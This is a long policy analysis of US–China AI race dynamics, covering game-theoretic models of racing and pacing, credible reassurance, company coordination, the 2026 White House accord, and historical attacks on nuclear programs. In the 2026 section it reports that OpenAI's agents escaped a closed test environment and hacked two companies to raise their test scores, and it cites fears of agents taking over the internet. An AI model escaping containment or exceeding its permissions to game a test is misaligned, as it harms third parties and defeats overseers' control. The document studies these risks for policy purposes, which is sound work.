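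Suppose instead that if one country waits, its rival might wait too, leaving both with 0. In the example, waiting is then better if the chance of the rival waiting exceeds 40 percent. If ruin means a loss of 1,000, a chance of just over 4 percent is enough. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters a great deal once a government thinks its rival might also hold back. Tan's result is best read as a warning about what happens once trust is gone, and it is weak evidence that a race must reach that point.

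Greater fear of AI can even make governments race faster if each thinks it is the more careful one. Tan calls the extra incentive to go first the "saviour premium" and sets it equal to the cost of ruin, D, multiplied by the difference between the two sides' chances of deploying safely. If a government thinks it has a 60 percent chance of deploying safely and its rival has a 50 percent chance, a ruin cost of 100 adds 10 to the value of going first, and a ruin cost of 1,000 adds 100.

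Sharing the value of safe AGI works better than stressing the danger. In the example, the suicide region disappears if the second country is guaranteed about 45 percent of that value, which is close to an equal split and much more than a leader would probably offer willingly.

The size of the lead matters again in this model once the countries can see it. Tan expects that if reliable monitoring showed the rival couldn't deploy for a long time, the leader would stop worrying about being beaten and take more care. But if the trailing side learned that the leader was about to deploy, it might rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with a promise to share the benefits.

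### Persuading a rival that it is safe to lose

If the fear of losing drives the danger, the leading country could try to reduce that fear without giving up its lead. Brundage and Werner argue that Washington should reassure Beijing that it does not mean to use AI to destabilize Communist Party rule. Reassurance would give Chinese leaders more room to be careful. If they thought Washington had that aim, they might cut corners on safety, speed up plans to invade Taiwan or attack weak points in the chip supply.

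*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could credibly reassure other countries that, if it gained a decisive advantage, it would not use it to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest don't think such an advantage is certain or even likely, but a rival might attack out of fear of it.

The commitment problem makes this hard, and AI makes the problem worse. A penalty that would restrain America today might seem trivial after AI had made it much richer and stronger. America's intentions might also change, because new leaders take office or the prospect of dominance changes what current leaders want.

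A government can't prove that its intentions are peaceful by making an upfront sacrifice. One that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would gain even more from avoiding an attack than a peaceful one would, so it would make any upfront sacrifice that a peaceful government would. Patell and Guest conclude that a penalty works only if the government incurs it by breaking its word, and only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from doing so.

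They also give a simple condition for when a promise stops being good enough. Let p be the probability that a peaceful leader later turns aggressive. If a preventive conflict would cost the rival c, and being dominated would cost it V, the rival holds back only when

p ≤ c/V.

If a lagging state would lose 20 from conflict and 100 from domination, it will tolerate up to a 20 percent risk that the leader will change its mind and dominate it. If it could sabotage the leader's project and lose only 5, it will tolerate up to a 5 percent risk. Reassurance is therefore harder when the lagging state would lose little from sabotage, which is a problem for deterrence schemes such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

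### Three measures and their credibility

Congress could pass a law against surprise attack that requires the president to consult Congress before any first strike and restricts the exceptions that let a president delay telling legislators about covert operations. The law would be public, and breaking it would be politically damaging.

Such a law looks like a weak safeguard for Beijing. Presidents have often read limits on their war powers narrowly. For example, the Obama administration argued that its 2011 air strikes in Libya did not amount to "hostilities" under the relevant law. A reform proposed in 2014 covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-enabled attack might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. A later Congress could also repeal the law. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president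 for breaking a promise to an adversary if they thought the country had gained from it.

The United States could back a promise not to attack a rival by keeping a large share of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and using them remotely. If it attacked, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This is better designed than a law because the United States would keep the use of the chips only while it kept its promise, and the arrangement wouldn't depend on voters or a later president's good character.

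The arrangement's weakness is that the penalty may be too small. If an aggressive government valued domination at 100, the threat of losing chips worth 30 wouldn't stop it. The government might also seize the chips by force, although it would have to attack the host and its rival at the same time. And it could build more chips at home, so the arrangement would need limits on domestic computing power too. Patell and Guest regard the idea as speculative and far outside current policy. The arrangement might be more useful for buying time, because a rival that expected to catch up in two years would need protection only until then.

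Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. He admits that there is too little trust for such promises to work alone, so his strategy also includes better intelligence about AI progress, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and, most importantly, resilience. To become resilient, both governments could hide, disperse and harden their AI facilities, defend them actively, and prepare their societies to keep running after an attack. He calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium". *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) makes a similar proposal that also aims to avoid disaster without trying to win or slow the race.

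Mazarr presents this as a return to the logic that kept the nuclear peace, that each superpower could still retaliate after being attacked. He thinks the threat behind MAIM isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

The pledge is easy to make and to break, so it adds little by itself. Resilience is much more credible because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. If China were confident that it could absorb an American attack and retaliate, a change of president in Washington would be less frightening. But resilience takes years to build, and the trailing side might be tempted to strike before the leader finished protecting its data centers. American resilience also does little to reassure China, which has to be confident in its own defenses. Washington could help mainly by not trying to undermine those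 defenses, which would mean accepting that its lead would never become decisive.

Mazarr's optimism also depends on his expectation of gradual progress, and he acknowledges that the calm could end if a single, profound threshold appeared.

### Why governments would still watch the gap

The traditional reply is that intentions can change faster than capabilities. An election can replace a cautious president with an aggressive one in a day, while a rival that has fallen far behind may need years to catch up. A prudent government therefore plans for what its rival could do, whatever its rival says it wants. Patell and Guest support this reply when they describe the danger that leaders will change their minds as dominance comes within reach. Mazarr's own strategy also supports it, since it requires the United States not to fall decisively behind.

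The reply is less convincing for AI than for battleships or missiles. A thief can copy a model in far less time than a shipyard needs to build a fleet, so a lead in AI may also disappear quickly. Governments have trouble judging AI capabilities from outside. If they can measure neither intentions nor capabilities well, it isn't obvious that they should ignore evidence about intentions.

In practice, the size of the lead and beliefs about stakes and intentions multiply each other. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, and a 50 percent chance that Washington would abuse one. With a modest American lead, Beijing thinks the United States has a 40 percent chance of gaining that advantage if one is possible, so the overall risk is 10 percent. With a wide lead, the 40 percent rises to 90, and the overall risk to 22.5 percent. If Beijing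 would tolerate a risk of up to 20 percent, as in the earlier example, the wider lead is enough to make it consider an attack.

Washington could bring the risk back down to about 11 percent by halving Beijing's doubts about its intentions, which would have the same effect as halving Washington's chance of getting the advantage. But a new president could undo the reassurance, and that would be more dangerous with a wider lead. With the wide lead, Beijing would consider attacking once it thought Washington was more than about 44 percent likely to abuse a decisive advantage, whereas with the modest lead it would tolerate the risk even if it were certain of abuse.

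## Whether leaders use a lead to be careful

If a wider lead makes the trailing side more likely to attack, the leader should gain something that justifies the risk. A wide lead improves safety, as those who favor one claim, only if the leader uses the extra time for precautions. The leader could equally use that time to develop new products or get further ahead. In the United States, the choice also falls to several competing companies, none of which controls the national lead.

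### A country's lead and a company's lead

Suppose the best American company is one month ahead of the second-best American company and eight months ahead of the best Chinese company, so the American lead is eight months. If the leading company stops for four months to test its systems, the second company passes it after one month. The frontier, meaning the capability of the most advanced system anywhere, stands still for only that month, and the company that stopped ends up three months behind the new leader.

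If all three stop for four months, the frontier does not advance during that time. The United States is still four months ahead of China, and no American company has lost ground to another. American companies can therefore use the national lead only by stopping together.

Export controls can lengthen that lead, but the companies spend the extra months on safety only if they agree to slow down or the government makes them.

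An agreement between companies could violate competition law, which generally forbids rivals to coordinate how much they produce. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Even if an agreement were lawful, each company would be tempted to break it.

### When rivals slow down without being forced

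In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two profit-seeking companies would hold back voluntarily. At every moment, each company chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents what safety research and institutions can handle, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier passes it, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pausing does not remove this risk immediately, since a system already past the threshold stays dangerous until safety research catches up.

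Until a disaster happens, a company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability advances. Because α is larger than β, both companies gain if they advance together.

The model's pacing strategy works as follows:

- The follower races until it draws level.
- The leader races to a chosen distance beyond the threshold, which may be zero, and then stops. It waits for safety research or its rival to catch up.
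- Once the two are level, they pause until the threshold reaches them, and then both advance with it at speed g.

If the frontier is already too far past the threshold, no company stops. Waiting for safety would take so long that the companies would lose a lot of growth and still be in danger for most of the wait.

A leader that follows this strategy gives up its entire lead, and in return its rival will also be careful from then on.

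Whether the strategy is stable depends on the size of the risk. The simplest case is a constant risk, λ, whenever the frontier is past the threshold. If both companies race instead of keeping to the safe speed, they go faster by 1 − g, and their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). Pacing together is better for both if the risk is at least that large:

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

If the rival will race whatever the leader does, the rival's progress will hurt the leader either way. Slowing to the safe speed would therefore mean giving up the full return on the leader's own progress, (1 − g)α. The leader prefers to keep racing unless λ is greater than (1 − g)α.

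For example, if α is 60 percent a year, β is 40 percent a year, and safety research advances at half the maximum speed, the two cutoffs are 10 and 30 percent a year.

| Risk past the threshold, per year | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Only racing |
| 10% to 30% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 30% | Only pacing |

In the middle band, each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With a risk of 20 percent a year and a discount rate of 25 percent, pacing together is worth two-thirds more to each company than racing together, but neither can secure that gain by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which a leader slows to the safe speed until its rival draws level, but the rival keeps racing. The leader ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had never slowed, a small loss but enough to make a profit-maximizing company race.

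Faster safety research makes restraint easier because the safe speed is then closer to full speed, so a company gives up less growth by keeping to it. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 4 and 12 percent. This is more encouraging than the risk compensation in Stafford and colleagues' model, where safer technology can tempt states to deploy it sooner. Patience also helps if the risk grows as the frontier moves further past the threshold, because a patient company cares more about the greater dangers that come later. Secrecy about unreleased systems makes restraint harder.

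If fiercer rivalry raises β from 40 to 50 percent, the lower cutoff falls from 10 to 5 percent, because its rival's progress cancels most of what each company gains by racing. The upper cutoff stays at 30 percent. Fiercer rivals therefore have more to gain from a truce, but they are no less tempted to race if they don't expect one.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Their model is too pessimistic for governments, though, because it makes the simplifying assumption that a disaster costs the companies only their profits. A government should also count the harm to its citizens, which would make pacing easier to sustain.

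Another simplification, that nobody ever wins this race, seems more important and points the other way. A leader that lets its rival catch up loses some profit but can't be dominated. A government that thought AI would give someone a decisive advantage would find it much harder to stop and wait. For the United States, the pacing strategy would mean letting China catch up, which most American advocates of caution want to avoid.

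### What competition adds to the danger

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models only two companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) allows for more, and estimates how much faster they develop AI than they would under a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of a large commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company wipes out the value of every company.

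A company that considers delaying by a month compares the reduction in risk with what the delay would cost it. Gan shows that a racing company accepts the delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here V is how much a month's delay reduces the cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the whole takeoff period. N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly discount rate. κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

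The discount rate is multiplied by N because each company counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The last term represents the fear of losing the prize to a competitor. In the main example, with three companies, r is 0.0025 (0.25 percent), κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5. A company will then accept a month's delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard by at least about 0.083. For scale, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Under a rule that applied to all three companies and maximized their joint value, a cut of 0.0025 would be enough to justify the delay, because no company would lose its place.

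| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three under a common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

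If one of the three companies cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the unlimited common rule achieves.

The two common rules in the table suggest how much a national lead could improve safety. If all three companies were American and China kept up its own pace, a 12-month delay would use up a one-year lead and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. The unlimited rule delays the end of the takeoff period by 51 months. Even the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hopes for would cover less than half of that delay. On these numbers, coordination among American companies would be well worth having, but most of the possible gain in safety would require China to slow down too.

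The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability, and then sets the strength of the competition to produce that result. The model therefore can't prove that competition drives real companies, though it can show that impatience and shared danger alone wouldn't explain such a fast race. In a milder version, where racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the common rule reduces that chance to about 4 percent, and competition explains less of the difference.

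The companies in the model also start at the same point and never react to each other's progress, so the model doesn't show what a company with a large lead would do. But the effect of adding competitors fits the idea that companies have less opportunity to be careful when they face more competitors.

Requiring more safety work without limiting speed only partly reduces the risk of catastrophe. If every company had to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent, racing companies would respond by putting all the rest into capability. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. If the companies also followed a common rule on capability research, the chance would be about 4 percent.

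Gan finds that companies would also slow down as much as they do under a common rule if they all published their discoveries immediately. None could get ahead, so none would have a reason to hurry. But foreign rivals could read the publications too, so a policy that made American companies more careful by removing their leads over each other might also remove the country's lead over China.

### What companies and the White House did in 2026

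American companies had an unusually strong reason to slow down in 2026. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a test of hacking skill. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training, and that the industry might have to pace development so that society could prepare for new capabilities. OpenAI did slow down, but in response to an accident, and a company with no lead might have done the same.

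A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The letter asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but it did not ask for a pause.

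The letter treated foreign competition as a reason to coordinate. It argued that no company or country could slow things down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. This is close to the middle band of Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which everyone would prefer to pace but nobody wants to go first.

In September, Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that, judging by the OpenAI incident, a similar but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability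 could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time to make their systems safer.

His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its competitors did.

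China appears in the essay mainly as a limit on how far to slow down. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejected a complete stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wanted talks with China on safety but also wanted to keep the export controls that hold it back.

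This is some evidence that a wider lead is safer, since Amodei's willingness to slow down seems to depend on America staying ahead. If China caught up, his argument would give him a reason to speed up again. The argument also suits Anthropic's commercial interests.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all voiced support for pacing. Critics doubted that the companies should be in charge of it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. A general slowdown might preserve the leader's position, so a company's support for one doesn't show that it would give anything up.

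Others saw China as a reason to press on. The opinion article *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) approvingly cited posts by President Trump about who would win. In early October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. But Amodei praised Trump's administration for steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for four layers of control at each company: internal monitoring of what its models can do and how they behave, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results.

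Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and sets no penalties. The accord mentions that laws might follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." The article describes American dominance in AI as increasingly central to how Trump sees his legacy, but it doesn't mention China as a reason for the accord's light touch. Amodei signed the accord and told reporters it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

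Because the accord doesn't limit speed, Gan concludes that it won't slow the race. Each company still gains as much as before by going faster, and making the four layers compulsory by law wouldn't change that. The audits could still reduce the danger by improving safety work. They could also matter later, since companies are more likely to keep to a limit on speed if outsiders can check that their competitors are doing the same.

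Later proposals came closer to setting a limit. Amodei's November essay outlined a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and require proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each limit. They stressed the danger of losing human control, and said they would rather never build superintelligence than accept that loss.

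OpenAI suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. On December 4, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures on that measure and offered to collaborate, but he objected that it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The limit won't stop the race if a company can make its models more capable without raising their scores.

### Signs that a lead is buying caution

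Safety policies and new committees are weak evidence of caution, because a company might adopt them anyway to please customers or regulators. A company shows caution more convincingly when it gives up something it could have had, for example by holding back a finished model for further testing while a competitor is about to release a similar one. Amodei says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders can't easily check such a claim, which is one reason his proposal for evaluators inside the companies is useful.

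Evaluators could also look at how a company divides its computing power. A larger share for safety is a good sign of caution, but a falling share for capability research would be a clearer one. In Gan's model, a company can increase its safety share and race faster at the same time by taking computing power away from its customers.

A shrinking lead is harder to interpret. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a careful leader lets its rival catch up, but a leader whose research had gone badly would look the same from outside. To tell them apart, it would help to know whether the leader could have gone faster but chose not to, and for how long.

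The country as a whole uses its lead to be careful only if all the leading American companies slow down together. Suppose export controls lengthen the American lead from six months to twelve. If companies keep improving their models at the same pace and still test each one for two months before release, they have used none of the extra six months to be careful. China would have more reason to worry, and nobody would be any safer from an accident. If every leading company instead tested each model for five months, half of the extra time would go into safety, and the United States would still be further ahead than before.

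## Whether a trailing power would attack: the historical and simulated evidence

The argument that a wide lead is dangerous depends on the prediction that China, if it fell far enough behind, would attack before American AI became too strong. No government is known to have used force to stop a rival's progress in AI. The closest precedent is the history of attacks on nuclear programs, because those programs also threatened to make a rival much more dangerous within a few years.

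### The record of attacks on nuclear programs

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Such cases were more likely when the two countries had a history of violent conflict, when the target's government was highly authoritarian, and when the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged. The result for violent conflict was significant at the 1 percent level, and another team later reproduced it from the original data and code.

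Attacks on nuclear programs are rare. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts "more than a dozen" occasions since 1941 on which a state targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. Most came during wars that had started for other reasons. British commandos and Allied bombers attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in the 1991 Gulf War. Good Authority, a political science site, listed only two peacetime strikes, both by Israel, in a count made some years before the 2025 bombing of Iran.

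In a result that sounds alarming for AI, an earlier version of the study (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2009) found no support for the idea that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. States accepted substantial harm to themselves if they thought a particular rival's bomb would be a serious threat.

That tells us little about attacking the United States, because the study's targets had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Individual decisions also suggest that states do weigh the consequences of attacking. Fuhrmann notes that the United States decided against bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. India dropped a plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation.

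### Strong states against weaker ones

The United States had its best chance to fight a preventive war between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs. Its arsenal was small at first, with about 50 bombs in mid-1948. In 1949, a military committee estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in the meantime.

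The debate over preventive war intensified after the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949. A year later, the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, suggested in a public speech that America should be willing to start a war to secure peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. In 1953, President Eisenhower wondered privately whether the country had a duty to future generations to fight sooner rather than later. Around the end of 1954, his administration rejected preventive war in its policy papers, even though American leaders had seen a wide lead disappear and knew the harm that might follow.

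American leaders also decided against attacking China's nuclear program. Fuhrmann reports that President Kennedy seriously considered force, with options that included tactical nuclear weapons and saboteurs from Taiwan. In July 1963, American diplomats raised the idea of joint action with Moscow, but Khrushchev showed no interest. President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, a month before the first Chinese test. A State Department study had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not much change the balance of power. In terms of Powell's model, the expected shift in power was too small to justify a war.

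Israel attacked nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but these were unusually easy targets. Each country's nuclear program depended on one facility, and neither country was close to a bomb. The raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian and did not start a war. Before attacking the Syrian reactor, Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush later wrote that the mission would have been militarily simple, but he refused because he expected "severe blowback" from an attack without warning.

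Fuhrmann, writing more than a decade before the war of June 2025, thought Iran's many facilities made a successful attack much less likely than in Iraq or Syria. Israel nevertheless bombed nuclear and military sites for 12 days and killed nuclear scientists, and American bombers struck three sites, including an enrichment plant under a mountain. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. An attacker may therefore strike a program spread over many sites even if it cannot be sure of destroying it. The case also fits Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding about past violence, since Israel and Iran had attacked each other directly in 2024.

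Whether such attacks work is less clear. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* finds that air strikes may halt a program temporarily, but can also push it underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security. An attacked AI developer might likewise rebuild in secret, and both governments would then know less about the real lead.

### The attacker is usually the stronger side

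In all the cases above where a state struck in peacetime, the attacker was stronger than its target and wanted to stop the target from catching up. A Chinese attack on American AI would instead be a strike on a richer country with a larger nuclear arsenal. The nuclear record is therefore a better guide to what the United States might do if its lead were shrinking than to what China might do.

Burdette and Demelash (2025) reach a conclusion that fits this pattern in their RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. After working through three scenarios, they judge preventive war unlikely, but think a state is more likely to start one to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining a monopoly. Patell and Guest place this assessment of the danger at the low end of expert opinion and that of Hendrycks and his coauthors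 at the high end.

Weaker states have sometimes considered attacking stronger ones. The table sets several of these cases beside the more familiar kind.

| Possible attacker | Target | Attacker's position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1945–1954 | Soviet Union | Stronger | Debated and rejected |
| United States, 1963–1964 | China | Stronger | Considered and rejected |
| Soviet Union, 1969 | China | Stronger, but China had the bomb | Considered, no attack |
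| Israel, 1981 and 2007 | Iraq, Syria | Stronger | Attacked |
| Israel and United States, 2025 | Iran | Stronger | Attacked |
| Libya, 1981 | Israel | Weaker | Sought help, no attack |
| Pakistan, 1984 | India | Weaker | Considered, no attack |
| Iraq, 1991 | Israel | Weaker | Fired missiles during a war and missed |
| Japan, 1941 | United States | Weaker | Attacked |

Fuhrmann's survey also covers Libya, Pakistan and Iraq. Libya wanted to hit Israel's Dimona reactor in revenge for Osiraq, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union would help. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona in 1991, when it was already at war with a US-led coalition, but did not come close to hitting it. Weakness seems to have stopped these governments more often than lack of motive did. China has far better missiles and hackers than any of them had, so these cases are not entirely reassuring about it.

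### Japan, Germany and the Soviet Union

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 is the clearest modern example of a weaker state striking a stronger one before the gap between them grew. The United States had begun a huge naval expansion in 1940, and Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 percent of the American fleet's size to about 30 percent by 1944. In the summer of 1941, the United States, which had been supplying about four-fifths of Japan's oil, cut it off. Japanese leaders planned to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, fortify their gains, and inflict enough losses that the United States would give up the war, since they did not expect to conquer it.

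Chip export controls somewhat resemble the oil embargo, since both threaten to leave the trailing side weaker each year. But China's navy can operate without the latest AI chips, whereas Japan's needed oil to move. Japan was also already fighting a large war in China, which it refused to abandon in exchange for oil. The case shows that a government can attack a rival it does not expect to defeat outright if it thinks waiting is worse. But the United States had no nuclear weapons in 1941, so the case is weak evidence that a government would attack a rival able to destroy its cities within hours.

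In 1914, Germany feared being overtaken by Russia, which planned to complete a major expansion of its army by 1917. That spring, the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told the foreign minister that Germany should fight while it could still win.

Historians disagree about how much fear of decline explains Germany's decisions in 1914. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders wanted to dominate Europe and used the July 1914 crisis to start the war they needed. Critics such as Gerhard Ritter thought German policy was more defensive. Others think German leaders took a calculated gamble, hoping Russia would back down and let Austria-Hungary crush Serbia. In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark spreads the responsibility among several powers. If Fischer was right, fear of decline helped decide when Germany started a war it wanted anyway. On the other accounts,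 it did more to make leaders accept a risk they might otherwise have avoided.

Either way, Germany was more like a leader losing its advantage than a state that had already fallen behind. The case is relevant to China because Germany accepted war with great powers that could hit back hard.

The Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949 is a better match. It trailed a nuclear-armed rival in a technology that might have proved decisive, and the American lead lasted about four years, well within the range this report calls wide. Stalin responded with a crash program under his security chief, Lavrenty Beria. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave Soviet scientists the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. The program also took the kind of shortcuts that people worry about in an AI race. Its plutonium complex in the Urals exposed workers to dangerous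 levels of radiation and dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River.

The American nuclear monopoly did not stop Moscow from blockading West Berlin in 1948, but Moscow did not attack the American nuclear program. This is weaker evidence than it seems that a trailing power prefers stealing technology and catching up to attacking, because Stalin had no practical way to bomb laboratories in New Mexico and had good reason to think he would soon have a bomb of his own. A Chinese government that could attack and had lost hope of catching up would face a different choice.

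### The doubts and the replies

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see three dangers in a race between the superpowers: a country may lose the race, the race may cause a war, or humanity may lose control of the resulting AI. On the risk of war, they take seriously the possibility that nobody would launch a preventive attack.

Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and leaders with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. Even if they took it seriously, they might doubt that cyberattacks would stop a rival's project. Bombing the rival's data centers would mean attacking a nuclear power for doing something apparently harmless, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either government going to war for that reason.

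They reply that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that a government might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. A government would be especially likely to take that risk if it could see its rival's AI systems rapidly improving themselves. They add that the race could raise tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims as its territory.

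The Cuban example is weaker evidence than it seems. The United States was again the stronger side, with far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. It had photographs of the missiles and chose a naval blockade over an air strike. Khrushchev had tried to narrow the gap by secretly moving missiles closer, not by attacking. Rapid AI self-improvement would be harder to detect in photographs, because a data center looks much the same from above whatever its computers are doing.

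The point about science fiction was stronger a few years ago. By the autumn of 2026, President Trump had declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and signed the White House accord on superintelligence. Opinion in Beijing is harder to judge. IAPS finds that China monitors American AI closely, but that influential people there doubt superintelligence is coming.

Leaders' beliefs about AI may strongly affect whether they attack. According to the newsletter Import AI's reading of a later version of the RAND paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, AI could make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Advisers who warn leaders how powerful AI could become may therefore make them more willing to attack a rival's project. Saying nothing is also risky because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, leaders who dismiss superintelligence may also underestimate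 the risk of losing control of it.

A trailing side could also make war more likely without deciding on a preventive attack. If it feared that American AI could soon find and destroy its nuclear forces, it might let computers decide when to launch them, which would make a false alarm more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues think this could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Fearon doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power, but his doubts would do little to reduce this danger if the trailing government did not share them.

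### What simulations add

Because there is so little direct historical evidence, researchers have turned to wargames. In *Algorithmic Stability*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that claims that AI destabilizes deterrence have rarely been tested. Researchers have since run more wargames, but these are better at showing how a crisis might unfold than how likely it is.

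Intelligence Rising is one of the best-known games in which teams play governments and companies as AI advances. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China within the first hour, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

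This is a good illustration of how a policy meant to widen a lead could cause a crisis, but it isn't independent evidence that such a policy would, because the moderator, not the players, linked chip controls to invasion. Across many sessions of the game, players have repeatedly reached international agreements that then came under strain, and cybersecurity has often been critical to the result.

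RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are a larger effort, with 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time, according to Rich Girven of RAND. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential* that each exercise gives participants a crisis for American security that is also a step toward a world transformed by AI, and that a simulated national security adviser leads the discussion. RAND runs the exercises to find out how the United States should prepare, so they are useful for spotting gaps in American plans, but they are not designed to reveal when Beijing would decide to attack.

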